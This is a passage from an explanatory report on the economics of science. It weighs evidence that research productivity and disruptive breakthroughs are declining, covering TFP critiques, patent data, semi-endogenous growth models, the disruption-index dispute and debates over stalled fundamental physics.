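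Guzey and his co-authors' sharpest criticism of the economy-wide figures is that they measure research output by TFP, which does not reliably track technology. American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16% and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its GDP per person had doubled.

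Free products make the problem worse. Wikipedia has over 60 times as many articles as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had, but almost no revenue. When people stopped buying the *Britannica*, measured GDP went down.

These are good reasons to doubt TFP as a record of invention over a decade or in a single country. They weaken the finding about research productivity much less, because most of the 41-fold decline comes from the rise in research effort. If true TFP growth in the 2000s had been twice the official rate, and the 1930s figure was accurate, the decline would still be about 20-fold. For there to have been no decline, true growth would have to have been 41 times the official rate, so an economy officially growing by 1% a year would really have been doubling about every two years.

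### Whether researchers are as good as they were

A field that hires many more researchers may have to hire less able ones. Average output per researcher then falls, even if ideas are no scarcer and everyone already in the field works as well as before. The economists Ekerdt and Wu formalized this in 2024. According to *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), their work showed that research productivity declines when workers of differing ability increasingly choose research over production, and that such declines are temporary. The shift towards research must stop at the ceiling Jones pointed out.

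Dividing research spending by wages is supposed to deal with part of this, because less able researchers normally earn less and so count as less than one full researcher. Guzey and his co-authors reply that pay varies much less than talent. Also, as more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, which holds down the average graduate's pay. Dividing by that pay would then overstate the rise in research effort. Bloom and his co-authors acknowledge this weakness, but they got similar results when they divided by GDP per person.

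By a rough calculation, if every researcher added since the 1930s were only half as talented as the original ones, effort would have risen 12-fold, not 23-fold, and research productivity would have fallen about 21-fold. Researchers may also duplicate one another's work. When Bloom and his co-authors assumed that doubling the number of researchers produces only 1.7 times as many ideas, they still found that research productivity in the whole economy halved every 17 years.

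Guzey and his co-authors try to remove the decline in research productivity for chips by combining several corrections. They start from the 8-fold rise in research effort that leaves out research unrelated to semiconductors. They halve it on the assumption that much semiconductor research now concerns other products, such as solar cells, and divide it by four because the best engineers may have left for software. They then halve it again because older companies are more bureaucratic. By this calculation, ideas have become twice as easy to find.

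They call this exercise hypothetical and find it implausible that the number of researchers needed has stayed constant. Only their first correction comes from data. With the last one, they also concede the main point, since a company that needs twice as many people because of bureaucracy has lower research productivity. Still, the exercise shows that the figure of 18 is uncertain and that the explanation need not be a shortage of ideas.

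Research effort has risen far more than growth, and this holds after every correction that anyone has measured. Whether ideas have become scarcer is a separate and much more disputed question.

### Patents per research dollar

Fort and her co-authors, who first circulated their paper in 2025, address the disputed question by separately examining how well companies turn research into ideas and how well they turn ideas into growth. Bloom and his co-authors observe only research and growth, not the ideas in between.

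They measured ideas by matching American patents to Census Bureau records of all private nonfarm companies with employees from 1977 onwards. These companies' research spending roughly tripled while growth in their sales per worker stayed fairly flat, which is consistent with the findings of Bloom and his co-authors. But patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose to about 1.5 times the initial level. The ratio fell when only listed companies were counted, which helps explain why earlier work found a decline. Manufacturers' share of patents dropped from over 70% in the 1970s to 30% in the 2010s, so studies limited to manufacturers or listed companies miss a growing part of American invention.

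Fort and colleagues also followed individual companies over time. In the late 1970s, a company that increased its research spending by 10% later got about 2.5% more patents. By the 2010s, the figure was 4.6%. This is evidence against the view that an extra dollar of research spending has become less effective, though the estimates are only correlations.

Patent counts are an imperfect measure of invention because companies keep some inventions secret and take out some patents mainly to obstruct competitors. Fort and her co-authors therefore repeated the analysis using citations from other companies' patents and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Both measures also rose per research dollar over the whole period, although breakthroughs surged around the time of the personal computer and the early internet and then fell back.

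They also found that companies whose stock of patents grew faster had faster growth in sales per worker, and that this relationship did not weaken. But after accounting for companies' own patents, the growth they had in common declined, especially after 2002. Possible causes include regulation, changes in competition and weaker spillovers from other companies' ideas. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

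Fort and her co-authors disagree with Bloom and his co-authors less than their papers' titles suggest, because the two groups define research productivity differently. Fort's group divides the number of new patents by research spending, while Bloom's group divides a percentage growth rate by research effort. Suppose 100 researchers produce 100 new patents in a field that already has 1,000, so the stock grows by 10%. Later, 300 researchers produce 450 patents in a field that has 10,000. Each researcher now produces 1.5 patents instead of one, but the stock grows by only 4.5%. Research productivity has risen by half on the first definition and fallen by 85% on the second.

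The patent evidence therefore casts doubt on the claim that researchers have fewer useful ideas, but it doesn't contradict the claim that a constant rate of growth takes more and more research. It also suggests that hiring more researchers may not be enough if the obstacle is bringing inventions to market. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* raises this possibility in response to hopes that large numbers of AI researchers would bring rapid growth by themselves.

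### Inventions that last less long

Another recent reassessment attributes the problem to competition. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) used Census Bureau data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and found that both the effect of research on a company's output and the return on an extra dollar of research had risen sharply. They infer that research is also going out of date faster, because rivals' research has become more effective too.

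Faster obsolescence can hide rising returns to research. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on research, and its accumulated knowledge loses 15% of its value each year. The value of that knowledge levels off at about $67 million. If the knowledge loses 30% a year instead, its value levels off at about $33 million, and the company has to spend $20 million a year to keep it at $67 million. Ando and colleagues conclude that faster obsolescence slows the build-up of research capital and so reduces its contribution to productivity growth.

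Their results are about what research is worth to the companies that pay for it, which can differ a lot from its value to society. A slightly better product may take a rival's entire market, giving its maker a large return, while customers gain only the small improvement. Companies can therefore earn high returns on research even when the economy grows slowly.

### Why research productivity might fall

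Some explanations treat the growing difficulty of finding new ideas as part of research itself. Later researchers have more to learn before they can add anything, and the economist Benjamin Jones documented in 2009 that inventors were getting their first patents at older ages and working in larger teams. New drugs must also compete with the good ones that already exist. But researchers' tools improve too, so research productivity reflects the net result of both changes. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a short post on the Progress Forum, argues that ideas get harder to find while people get better at finding them.

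Other explanations concern how societies organize and fund research. Established companies may do more research to defend their markets than to create anything new. Bloom and his co-authors also suggest, without testing it, that the decline in American public research spending as a share of GDP may have left companies with less basic science to build on. If so, neglect of basic research explains part of the fall in research productivity, and further cuts would make the problem worse.

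Whether research productivity has declined remained an open question in 2026. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, note that critics dispute the decline on several grounds and that other economists have criticized the critics' alternatives.

The case studies also measure progress only in products and health, where it can be quantified with yields, transistor counts and death rates. An argument about physics needs evidence on how much research effort a discovery about nature takes, which none of them measures. Growth clearly takes more research effort than it used to, but premise 3 as worded is about discoveries, and testing it for basic science requires other measures, such as how scientists cite one another's work.

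## What growth theory predicts when research gets harder

Growth takes more research effort than it used to, but economists disagree about what would happen if that effort fell. In some models, losing a tenth of the world's research slows growth forever, while in others growth recovers over a few decades but people end up a few per cent poorer than they would have been. The models differ mainly in one exponent of the equation that links research to new ideas.

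### The idea production function

Economists call this equation the idea production function. Jones and other growth theorists write it roughly like this:

$$\text{growth rate of } A = \alpha \, S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, which economists usually measure by TFP, and $S$ is effective research effort. The constant $\alpha$ sets the scale and is unrelated to the capital exponent in Solow's equation, also written $\alpha$.

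The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) determines how much idea output rises when more researchers work at the same time. If it is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If it is ¾, they produce only about 1.7 times as many, because some of them duplicate one another's work.

The exponent $\beta$ determines how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If $\beta$ is zero, the same number of researchers produces the same growth rate at any level of technology. If it is 1, doubling the level of technology halves the growth rate they produce, and if it is 3, doubling technology cuts that rate to an eighth.

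For technology to grow at a steady rate, the right-hand side of the equation must stay constant. Since $\alpha$ is fixed, $S^{\lambda}$ has to grow exactly as fast as $A^{\beta}$. Raising a quantity to a power multiplies its growth rate by that power, so $S^{\lambda}$ grows at $\lambda$ times the growth rate of effort and $A^{\beta}$ grows at $\beta$ times the growth rate of technology. Setting the two equal and dividing by $\beta$ gives

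$$\text{steady growth of technology} = \frac{\lambda \times \text{growth of research effort}}{\beta}$$

Bloom and colleagues found that American research effort had grown by 4.3% a year since the 1930s. They estimated $\beta$ by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity, about 5%, by TFP growth of about 1.5%. The estimate in their working paper is 3.4, which Jones rounds to 3. If $\lambda$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 3, steady growth is 4.3 ÷ 3, or about 1.4% a year. If $\beta$ is 3.4, it is about 1.3%. Actual TFP growth slowed over the period, so the economy was never exactly on a steady path.

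The size of $\beta$ also affects how much the choice of unit matters. If $\beta$ is above 1, even a fixed absolute gain in technology takes more research than before. American TFP roughly tripled while research productivity fell 41-fold in percentage terms, so the absolute gain per researcher fell about 14-fold. For chips, $\beta$ is only 0.2, and the number of transistors each researcher added rose enormously. The objection by Guzey and his co-authors that the result depends on the choice of unit is therefore much stronger for chips than for the whole economy.

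### Rival models of research and growth

$\beta$ is zero in both Romer's 1990 model and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1992 model. In Romer's model, researchers invent new products. In Aghion and Howitt's, they invent better versions of existing products, and each version improves on the last by a fixed percentage. In both models, a constant number of researchers keeps the economy growing at a constant rate forever. Economists call this fully endogenous growth, because decisions made within the economy, such as how much to spend on research, determine its long-run growth rate. A government that permanently increased the number of researchers would permanently raise the growth rate.

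Romer made this assumption because an engineer today may be no better educated than one a century ago, but can draw on everything engineers have learned since. *Draft for comment* quotes his caution that theory alone could not establish whether research opportunities were running out. He saw no sign in recent history that they were.

Five years later, Jones pointed out that the number of American scientists and engineers doing research and development had risen from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987. If growth were proportional to their number, an economy growing at 2% a year in 1950 would have been growing at about 10% by 1987, but no such increase occurred. Jones therefore allowed $\beta$ to be greater than zero, which produces semi-endogenous growth. Technology still comes from people doing research, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast research effort grows,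 so a one-off increase in research does not change it.

Samuel Kortum suggested in 1997 why ideas might get harder to find. In his model, researchers search at random, and an invention is worth patenting only if it beats the best one so far. Sporting records follow a similar pattern. If 100 equally talented people have tried an event, the next person has about a one in 100 chance of setting a record. The next 100 attempts produce 0.7 records on average, but the 0.7 after that takes 200 attempts, and the 0.7 after that takes 400. A steady flow of inventions therefore requires the number of researchers to keep growing by a constant percentage.

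In 1998 and 1999, Howitt and several other economists responded to Jones with models in which researchers spread out over more and more products. Total research can then rise without raising growth, but a cut in research per product still lowers growth permanently. The number of products does seem to rise with population, both over time and across countries, which is some evidence for these models. Bloom and his colleagues later used case studies to test whether researchers were spreading out in this way.

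Research effort has risen both within single products such as corn and within individual listed companies, which counts against these models. The corn evidence alone would be weaker, because more companies may now be breeding corn, and defenders could therefore count it as many products.

In 2007 Joonkyung Ha and Howitt challenged the semi-endogenous model, arguing that growth in American research effort had slowed after the 1950s without a matching slowdown in productivity growth. A defender of the model can answer that such slowdowns take time to appear. Jones calculates that growth of 2% would take 14 years to fall halfway to a new steady rate of 1% if $\beta$ is 3, 41 years if $\beta$ is 1, and about two centuries if $\beta$ is 0.2.

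The evidence favours the semi-endogenous model overall. Bloom and his co-authors found a positive $\beta$ almost everywhere they could estimate one, except for cotton when they included research on crop protection. Constant effort sustains constant growth only if $\beta$ is exactly zero, and even the value of 0.2 for chips rules that out. Economists still use and extend the model. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) combines it with Solow's account of capital, and there too, more intensive research changes long-run levels but not long-run growth rates.

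### A permanent 10% cut in research

Suppose technology is growing by 1.4% a year in two worlds. In the first, growth is semi-endogenous, with $\lambda$ at 1, $\beta$ at 3 and research effort growing by 4.3% a year. In the second, growth is fully endogenous and research effort is constant. Both worlds then permanently cut their research effort by 10%. Effort in the first keeps growing by 4.3% a year from its lower level.

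At first, the cut lowers growth by a tenth in both models, from 1.4% to about 1.3%. Growth stays at that lower rate forever in the fully endogenous model, but it recovers in the semi-endogenous model because researchers have used up fewer of the available ideas, so the next ones are easier to find than they would have been without the cut.

The table shows how far technology falls below the path it would have followed without the cut:

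| Years after the cut | Semi-endogenous | Fully endogenous |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 25 | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| 50 | 3.0% | 6.9% |
| 100 | 3.4% | 13.3% |
| Eventually | 3.5% | Keeps widening |

In the semi-endogenous case, a 10% cut in research effort eventually leaves technology about 3.5% below where it would have been. Effort grows by 4.3% a year, so the cut puts it about two and a half years behind schedule. Technology ends up behind by the same two and a half years, which at 1.4% growth a year is about 3.5%. Half of this gap opens in about 16 years, and long-run growth returns to 1.4%. This is a level effect, while the permanent slowdown in the other case is a growth effect.

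A level effect can still mean a large loss of output. If technology is 3.5% lower, output ends up about 5% lower, because businesses also install less equipment. Rich countries spend a little under 3% of output on research and development, so a 10% cut would save less than 0.3% of output a year. Since new technologies often take decades to spread, the actual losses would probably arrive later than in the model, where people use new ideas immediately.

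The effect of cutting research also varies between fields. For chips, where $\beta$ is 0.2, a permanent 10% cut in research would eventually leave each chip with about 41% fewer transistors than it otherwise would have had. But chips improve so quickly that this is a delay of only about a year and a half.

After ten years, technology would differ between the two worlds by only about 0.2%, far less than the uncertainty in any measurement of TFP. A government that cut research and saw growth hold up for a decade would therefore have learned very little about which model was right.

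If growth is semi-endogenous, a one-off loss of research effort would make people permanently poorer but would not permanently slow growth. The conclusion that AI investment endangers long-run growth is therefore wrong as worded, at least if the danger is such a loss. The example also concerns total research effort. A physicist who moves to a machine-learning laboratory is still doing research, so $S$ stays the same. The move would harm growth only if physics is worth more to the economy than the research that replaces it.

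### Why a field's share of research can mislead

Suppose, for illustration, that fundamental physics accounts for 0.5% of the world's research effort. If all of that research stopped and nothing replaced it, the semi-endogenous model predicts that technology would be less than 0.2% lower in the long run. A finance minister might reasonably conclude that physics hardly matters for growth.

The calculation assumes that an hour of physics research adds as much to technology as an hour of any other research. That would be wrong if physics has unusually large spillovers. If each physicist's work were worth ten times as much to other researchers and companies as the average researcher's, ending physics research would be like losing nearly 5% of all research, and technology would end up about 1.6% lower.

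Spillovers also make it hard to tell which field produced a gain. Bloom and his co-authors point out that progress in an unrelated branch of materials science might lead to a better computer chip. In their data, this would appear as higher research productivity at the chip companies, even though the gain began elsewhere.

Physicists could make a stronger claim within the same theory. Long-run growth depends on $\beta$, so anything that permanently makes ideas harder to find also permanently slows growth, even in the semi-endogenous model. Suppose discoveries about nature keep opening up new areas for engineers to explore, and that without them $\beta$ would rise from 3 to 3.3. Losing them would cut steady growth from 1.4% to 1.3%, about as much as the 10% cut does in the fully endogenous model. Some basic research may keep $\beta$ down in this way, but the growth models provide no evidence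 that fundamental physics does.

A field's spillovers could also be smaller than average, and a field that is interesting for other reasons might contribute almost nothing to technology. The size of its budget does not show how large its spillovers are.

A country has a further reason to undervalue its research. If it does 3% of the world's research and cuts a tenth of it, world effort falls by 0.3% and technology eventually ends up about 0.1% lower everywhere. The country keeps all the money it saves but bears only a small part of the loss. If many countries made the same choice, the combined loss could be serious.

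### Why harder ideas need not mean stagnation

*Draft for comment* argues that growth depends on research effort as well as research productivity, so the fall in productivity does not prove that growth must slow, despite frequent claims that it does. If research productivity falls 4% a year and effort grows 4% a year, growth stays constant. Chip makers kept Moore's Law going for decades in this way.

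History also suggests that growth need not slow when ideas get harder to find. Growth has sped up over the past thousand years, and one obvious reason is that there were more and more people to have ideas. If only the difficulty of finding ideas mattered, progress would have been fastest in prehistory, when people had discovered almost nothing.

Companies also have a reason to keep spending more on research as an economy grows, because an invention that improves products by 1% becomes worth more money. Kortum's model relies on this mechanism.

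Even if research effort stopped growing, technology would keep advancing indefinitely, though ever more slowly. With $\beta$ at 3 and constant effort, growth would fall from 1.4% a year to about 0.45% after 50 years and 0.27% after a century. Technology would be about 74% more advanced after 100 years, whereas steady growth of 1.4% would make it roughly four times as advanced.

How much research a constant public budget supports depends on how "constant" is defined. Because researchers' pay rises faster than consumer prices, a budget that keeps up only with those prices pays for fewer researchers every year. A budget fixed as a share of GDP pays for roughly the same share of the workforce, so research effort grows only as fast as the number of workers.

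### How long research effort can keep growing

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that world research effort is still growing, by less than 5% a year, and predicts that AI will add far more. Without AI, research effort can grow only if the workforce grows or a larger share of it does research. In Jones's accounts of American growth, the workforce grows by 1% a year and the share doing research by 2%.

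The share of workers doing research can rise for a long time but not forever. If 1% of workers do research and the share grows by 2% a year, it will reach about 7% after a century, and every worker will be a researcher after about 230 years. The rise would have to stop much sooner, because people also need food, houses and hospitals. Once it stops, research effort grows only as fast as the workforce, which is why Jones's long-run growth rate is only about 0.3% a year.

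Better education doesn't remove the limit. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive, someone with 20 years of it is about 2.7 times as productive as someone with none. The next generation of researchers, with the same 20 years, will be no more productive. Education would raise growth permanently only if people whose parents knew twice as much also learned twice as much per hour at school, and Jones sees essentially no evidence for that.

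Populous countries could supply many more researchers. Doubling the world's research effort would eventually raise the level of technology by about 26%, which is equivalent to reaching every later level 16 years early. Jones expects new researchers in China, India and elsewhere to bring extra growth. This would be a large benefit, but it is also a level effect and would fade once those countries stopped adding researchers.

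In semi-endogenous models, long-run growth therefore depends on population growth. Critics can object that Jones has only moved the problem, since his model requires population to grow by a constant percentage, just as Romer's requires knowledge to grow by a constant percentage. Jones replies that population grows in proportion to its size, as bacteria do when each cell divides into two. That is a good reason to expect exponential population growth if people have enough children.

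In many countries, people have too few children to replace themselves. Jones (2022) notes in *The End of Economic Growth?* that a stable population needs slightly more than two children per woman. The 2019 United Nations figures he used put the rate at 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. China's rate has since fallen to about one.

Jones considers a population that shrinks by 1% a year, with income per person initially growing by 1% a year. In the fully endogenous model, income per person levels off about 170% higher than today, compared with only 60% to 90% higher in the semi-endogenous model. He calls this the Empty Planet result, in which living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes.

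A shrinking population can do only a limited amount of research. If there are 10 million researchers this year and 1% fewer every year after that, they will do about a billion years of work in total, however long humanity survives. Today's researchers would do that much in a century if their number stayed the same. A limited amount of research produces a limited number of ideas, even if ideas are not getting harder to find. A small but stable population would do much better, because it would eventually do an unlimited amount of research.

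Fertility may recover. Jones mentions that groups with large families could come to make up more of the population, and that birth rates might rise if women's status in society improved. But he also finds that if a society goes too long with too few births, even the best policy from then on may fail to restore lasting growth.

This danger is much further off than any research budget now under discussion. In 2024 the United Nations projected that world population would grow until the 2080s, and the number of researchers could keep rising for some time after that as a larger share of people took up research.

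## Whether scientific breakthroughs are becoming rarer

Growth models treat ideas as a single quantity, but premise 3 is about discoveries, and people use "breakthrough" to mean different things. It can mean a result that redirects later research, or one that experts rank as highly important, whether or not it redirected research. Engineers and investors usually mean a result that changes what people can make.

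Two Nobel prizes in physics show how far these meanings can differ. The 2013 prize went to François Englert and Peter Higgs for predicting the Higgs boson, which CERN found in 2012. Physicists rank it among the great results of their field, but it has no practical use, and its discovery confirmed a theory they already accepted. The 2014 prize went to Isamu Akasaki, Hiroshi Amano and Shuji Nakamura for the blue light-emitting diode (LED). Engineers had been making red LEDs since the 1960s and understood the basic physics, but they needed a blue one to make efficient white LED lamps. The three also redirected research within their specialty, because most laboratories had given up on gallium nitride, the material they used.

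### The disruption index

Most evidence on whether research still changes direction comes from citations. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith devised the CD index for patents in 2017, and other researchers soon applied it to scientific papers. The letters stand for "consolidating" and "disruptive". A paper counts as disruptive, meaning it replaced the older work it cites, if later papers cite it without that work. If they cite both, it counts as consolidating, meaning it built on that work.

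The formula sorts later papers into three groups. $N_F$ is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, $N_B$ the number that cite both, and $N_R$ the number that cite only the references:

$$CD = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B + N_R}$$

Suppose a paper has two references. Over the next five years, six papers cite it but neither reference, two cite it along with one of its references, and two cite only the references. Its score is (6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4. The index runs from −1, when every later paper counted cites the paper together with its references, to 1, when every one cites it without them.

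James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper, the basis of most modern calculations of how materials behave, scores −0.22. Both led to Nobel prizes, so a low score doesn't mean a paper was unimportant.

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, using the citations each received in its first five years. They reported in *Nature* in 2023 that the average disruptiveness score of papers fell by around 90% or more between 1945 and 2010, depending on the field. In the physical sciences it fell from 0.36 to about zero. An early version of the study, *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), puts the steepest falls in the earlier decades and describes the decline in the physical sciences as more modest since about 1980.

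Curry and Waltman (2026) note in *Disruption eruption* that the Trump administration cited this result in a policy paper on restructuring American research funding.

### Papers with no references

When a paper has no references, $N_B$ and $N_R$ are both zero, because both count later papers that cite its references. A single citation then gives the paper the index's maximum score of 1. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with this score in the original data. A software bug had dropped them from the published histograms, but they still counted in the averages.

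Many of these perfect scores come from faulty records. Holst and his co-authors randomly sampled 100 papers that had a perfect score and no recorded references in SciSciNet, an open database. When they opened the papers, they found that 93 did have references, as did 98 of 100 patents. Older records are more likely to be incomplete, which could by itself make the average score decline. If 35% of the records from 1945 lacked references, compared with 3% of those from 2010, and all other papers averaged 0.02 in both years, the overall average would fall from 0.36 to 0.05 even if scientists had not changed how they work.

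When Holst and his co-authors removed the perfect scores, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank a good deal for patents. They also shuffled the citations at random while keeping the number of references in each paper the same. The shuffled data showed almost the same decline as the real data.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the critics had used bad data. About a fifth of the SciSciNet records that they could match to another database were not research. These included millions of editorials, obituaries and letters, 456 *For Dummies* guides and several Dr. Seuss books, none of which normally cite anything. Of the critics' 100 sampled papers, 48 also appeared in Web of Science, the database used in the original study, which had recorded the references correctly for 45 of them. Some important papers really have no references,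 including Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen's 1935 paper on quantum entanglement, so excluding every paper without recorded references would remove some real breakthroughs.

Park and his co-authors then ran the critics' own statistical model, which separates out papers without references, on the Web of Science data. Disruptiveness still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They compare this drop with the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning paper (0.131). Because most papers score close to zero, a rise of that size would lift a middle-ranked paper to the 93rd percentile.

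However, 0.082 is only about a fifth of the decline in the original averages, which was 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how to describe the numbers. Most of the original decline seems to come from papers without references, but a smaller decline remains after accounting for them.

*Nature* published both the critique and the reply in August 2026, almost three years after the critics had submitted theirs. The published critique has a milder title than the 2024 version and claims only that faulty data "can partially drive" the decline. But Vincent Ginis, who led the critics, said that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, according to his university (VUB, 2026). He added that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, announced that his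 team had refuted the criticism.

### Other tests of the decline

A second objection would apply even if every record were perfect. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argue that the index falls as researchers publish more papers with longer reference lists. If 30 more papers cited only the two references in the example above, the paper's score would drop from 0.4 to 0.1, although just as many papers would cite it without citing those references. After adjusting for this, Petersen and his co-authors found no clear trend between 1995 and 2015, and The Economist reports their claim that disruptiveness may even have risen after 2005. But their data begin after the steepest part of the reported decline, so they can't rule out an earlier fall.

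Funk and several colleagues have since collected the other studies of the question in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It lists 105, and a large majority report a decline. One covers 647,000 papers from the American Physical Society's journals and finds that disruptiveness has fallen since the 1940s. Another measures American patents by their wording instead of their citations and finds that their disruptive potential had dropped to about a quarter of its peak by 2010.

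The case is weaker than the number 105 suggests, because many of the studies use the same few databases and variants of the same index, so they could share the same errors. The evidence from outside citation data includes phones, cars, Japanese woodblock prints and Brazilian dance music. A company's first phone differs more from existing phones than its tenth does, but this probably reflects the normal life of a product and has little to do with whether scientists are running out of discoveries.

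Julien Larrègue and Yves Gingras doubt that the index measures innovation at all. Their paper, *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026), reanalyses data that other researchers had used to compare countries. Iraq and Nigeria ranked highest, with over 56% of their papers counted as disruptive, compared with 27% for China. They suspect that scientists in small or poorly funded research systems cite differently, perhaps replacing widely known references with local ones. Comparisons over time face a similar problem, because citation habits in 1950 differed from those of today. *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (2026) tested several well-known versions of the index, and none met both of its standards for accuracy.

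Funk has since acknowledged that citations are "kind of far from the thing that we really want to measure", as Curry (2026) reports in *Meta Morsels 3*.

Even if the index is right, breakthroughs may be rarer only as a share of all papers. In a study of 41 million papers, Wu and colleagues found that the share with a positive score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same over that period. If scientists make as many major discoveries each year as they did in the 1960s, while far more researchers publish many more papers, then each breakthrough takes more effort. This matches the evidence that research productivity has fallen for crops and chips.

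The share of papers that report breakthroughs will probably keep falling as scientists use AI to publish more. Castellacci and colleagues cite a study of 2.1 million preprints in which scientists who used AI language models published 24% to 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. If few of the extra papers contain major discoveries, the share will drop even if scientists make as many breakthroughs as before.

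### What physicists think of their own prizes

Rather than count citations, Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen asked scientists to judge discoveries directly. They reported the results in *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* (*The Atlantic*, 2018). Ninety-three physicists at leading universities compared 1,370 pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries and chose the more important in each pair. One pair might be the neutron, discovered in 1932, and the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, detected in the 1960s.

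Collison and Nielsen grouped the discoveries by the decade in which they were made, then calculated how often discoveries from one decade beat those from others. The 1910s to the 1930s did best, which is unsurprising because physicists were then developing quantum mechanics and testing general relativity. Scores fell afterwards, recovered somewhat in the 1960s and then fell again. The comparison stopped with the 1980s because the Nobel committee had honoured so little later work. When chemists and medical researchers made similar comparisons for their own prizes, they rated recent discoveries slightly higher than old ones.

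Spending on science and the number of scientists rose many times over during the same decades. Collison and Nielsen's main point was that even if later discoveries were as good as earlier ones, each would have cost far more.

Hindsight biases this design toward older discoveries. Every physics student learns about the neutron, and people have had over ninety years to find uses for it, so a discovery from 1985 is at a disadvantage. Physicists may also value what a discovery reveals about nature more than its practical uses. Most would probably choose the neutron over the blue LED, even though LEDs light many homes.

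The committee also awards only about one physics prize a year, to at most three people, so the survey can't measure how many discoveries physicists made. But if great discoveries had become much more common, the committee would have had more to choose from, and the winners should have become more impressive. The survey found no such improvement. This evidence is suggestive at best, because prizes often arrive decades late and a few odd choices could shift a decade's score.

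### Why a breakthrough might take more effort

One possible cause is what Benjamin Jones called the burden of knowledge, the growing amount that researchers must learn before they can add anything new. He found that American inventors were starting later, specializing more narrowly, and working in larger teams. In related work, he found that the age at which Nobel laureates did their prize-winning research rose by about six years during the twentieth century.

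Longer training alone can't explain much of the decline in research productivity. If scientists once worked from age 24 to 65 and now start at 30, their careers have shortened by about 15%. Specialization may reduce productivity more, because narrow experts are less likely to notice connections between fields, and large teams must spend time coordinating. Breakthroughs can also reduce how much students need to learn. After James Clerk Maxwell explained electricity, magnetism and light with one set of equations, students no longer had to learn them as separate subjects.

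Johan Chu and James Evans suggested in 2021 that new ideas have a harder time getting noticed in big fields. They examined 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received about 9% of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year, but 17% when it published 100,000. Chu and Evans think overloaded readers fall back on well-known papers, so a good new idea struggles to get enough attention to change the field. Like the disruption index, their evidence is based on citations, and scientists can use an idea without changing which papers they cite.

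Cautious funding may be another cause. Panels of experts tend to favour projects that look likely to work, and researchers who need a new grant every few years have good reason to propose them. In 2011 the economist Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues compared biomedical scientists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives long grants and tolerates early failure, with similar scientists on ordinary government grants. The institute's scientists published about twice as many papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations, but also more that flopped. The institute picks people it expects to succeed, so its selection may explain some of the difference.

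Ritter (2026) notes in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* that the White House science office appears to blame funding agencies and universities, while many economists think discoveries have become harder to make. Funders' caution could explain a decline, rather than just poor results, only if it had grown over time, which is difficult to measure.

The causes have different implications for budgets. If the burden of knowledge is the main problem, each discovery needs more trained people than before, and cutting a field's budget will reduce the number of discoveries it makes. If crowding is the main problem, a very large field might lose some papers without losing many breakthroughs. If cautious funding is the main problem, changing how agencies choose projects could do more good than giving them extra money.

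### Whether fundamental physics has stalled

Hossenfelder's complaint about beautiful equations is part of a broader claim that the foundations of physics have made little progress since the 1970s. Physicists have found new particles since then, including the W and Z bosons in 1983 and the top quark in 1995, but theorists had already predicted them. Theorists also expected, on grounds of elegance, that protons would decay and that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would produce the extra particles predicted by supersymmetry, a proposed extension of the Standard Model. Experiments have found no sign of either. Hossenfelder thinks theorists should look for real contradictions in existing theories, as Einstein did when he developed special relativity.

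Her critics reply that physicists have learned a great deal since the 1970s:

| Result | Year of discovery | What theorists expected | Effect on basic theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrinos change type, so they have mass | 1998 | The Standard Model gave them no mass | Needs an addition, and nobody knows which |
| The universe's expansion is speeding up | 1998 | Most expected it to be slowing down | Cause still unknown, usually called dark energy |
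| Higgs boson | 2012 | Predicted in 1964 | Confirmed the Standard Model |
| Gravitational waves, detected directly | 2015 | Predicted in 1916 | Confirmed general relativity |

The 1998 discoveries of dark energy and neutrino mass weaken any claim that fundamental physics has found nothing surprising. Hossenfelder can still answer that neither has led to a new theory. Physicists can describe dark energy with a constant that Einstein introduced in 1917, and they can add neutrino masses to the Standard Model without rewriting the rest of it. Both sides mostly accept these facts but disagree about whether finding something unexplained counts as progress or whether someone must also explain it.

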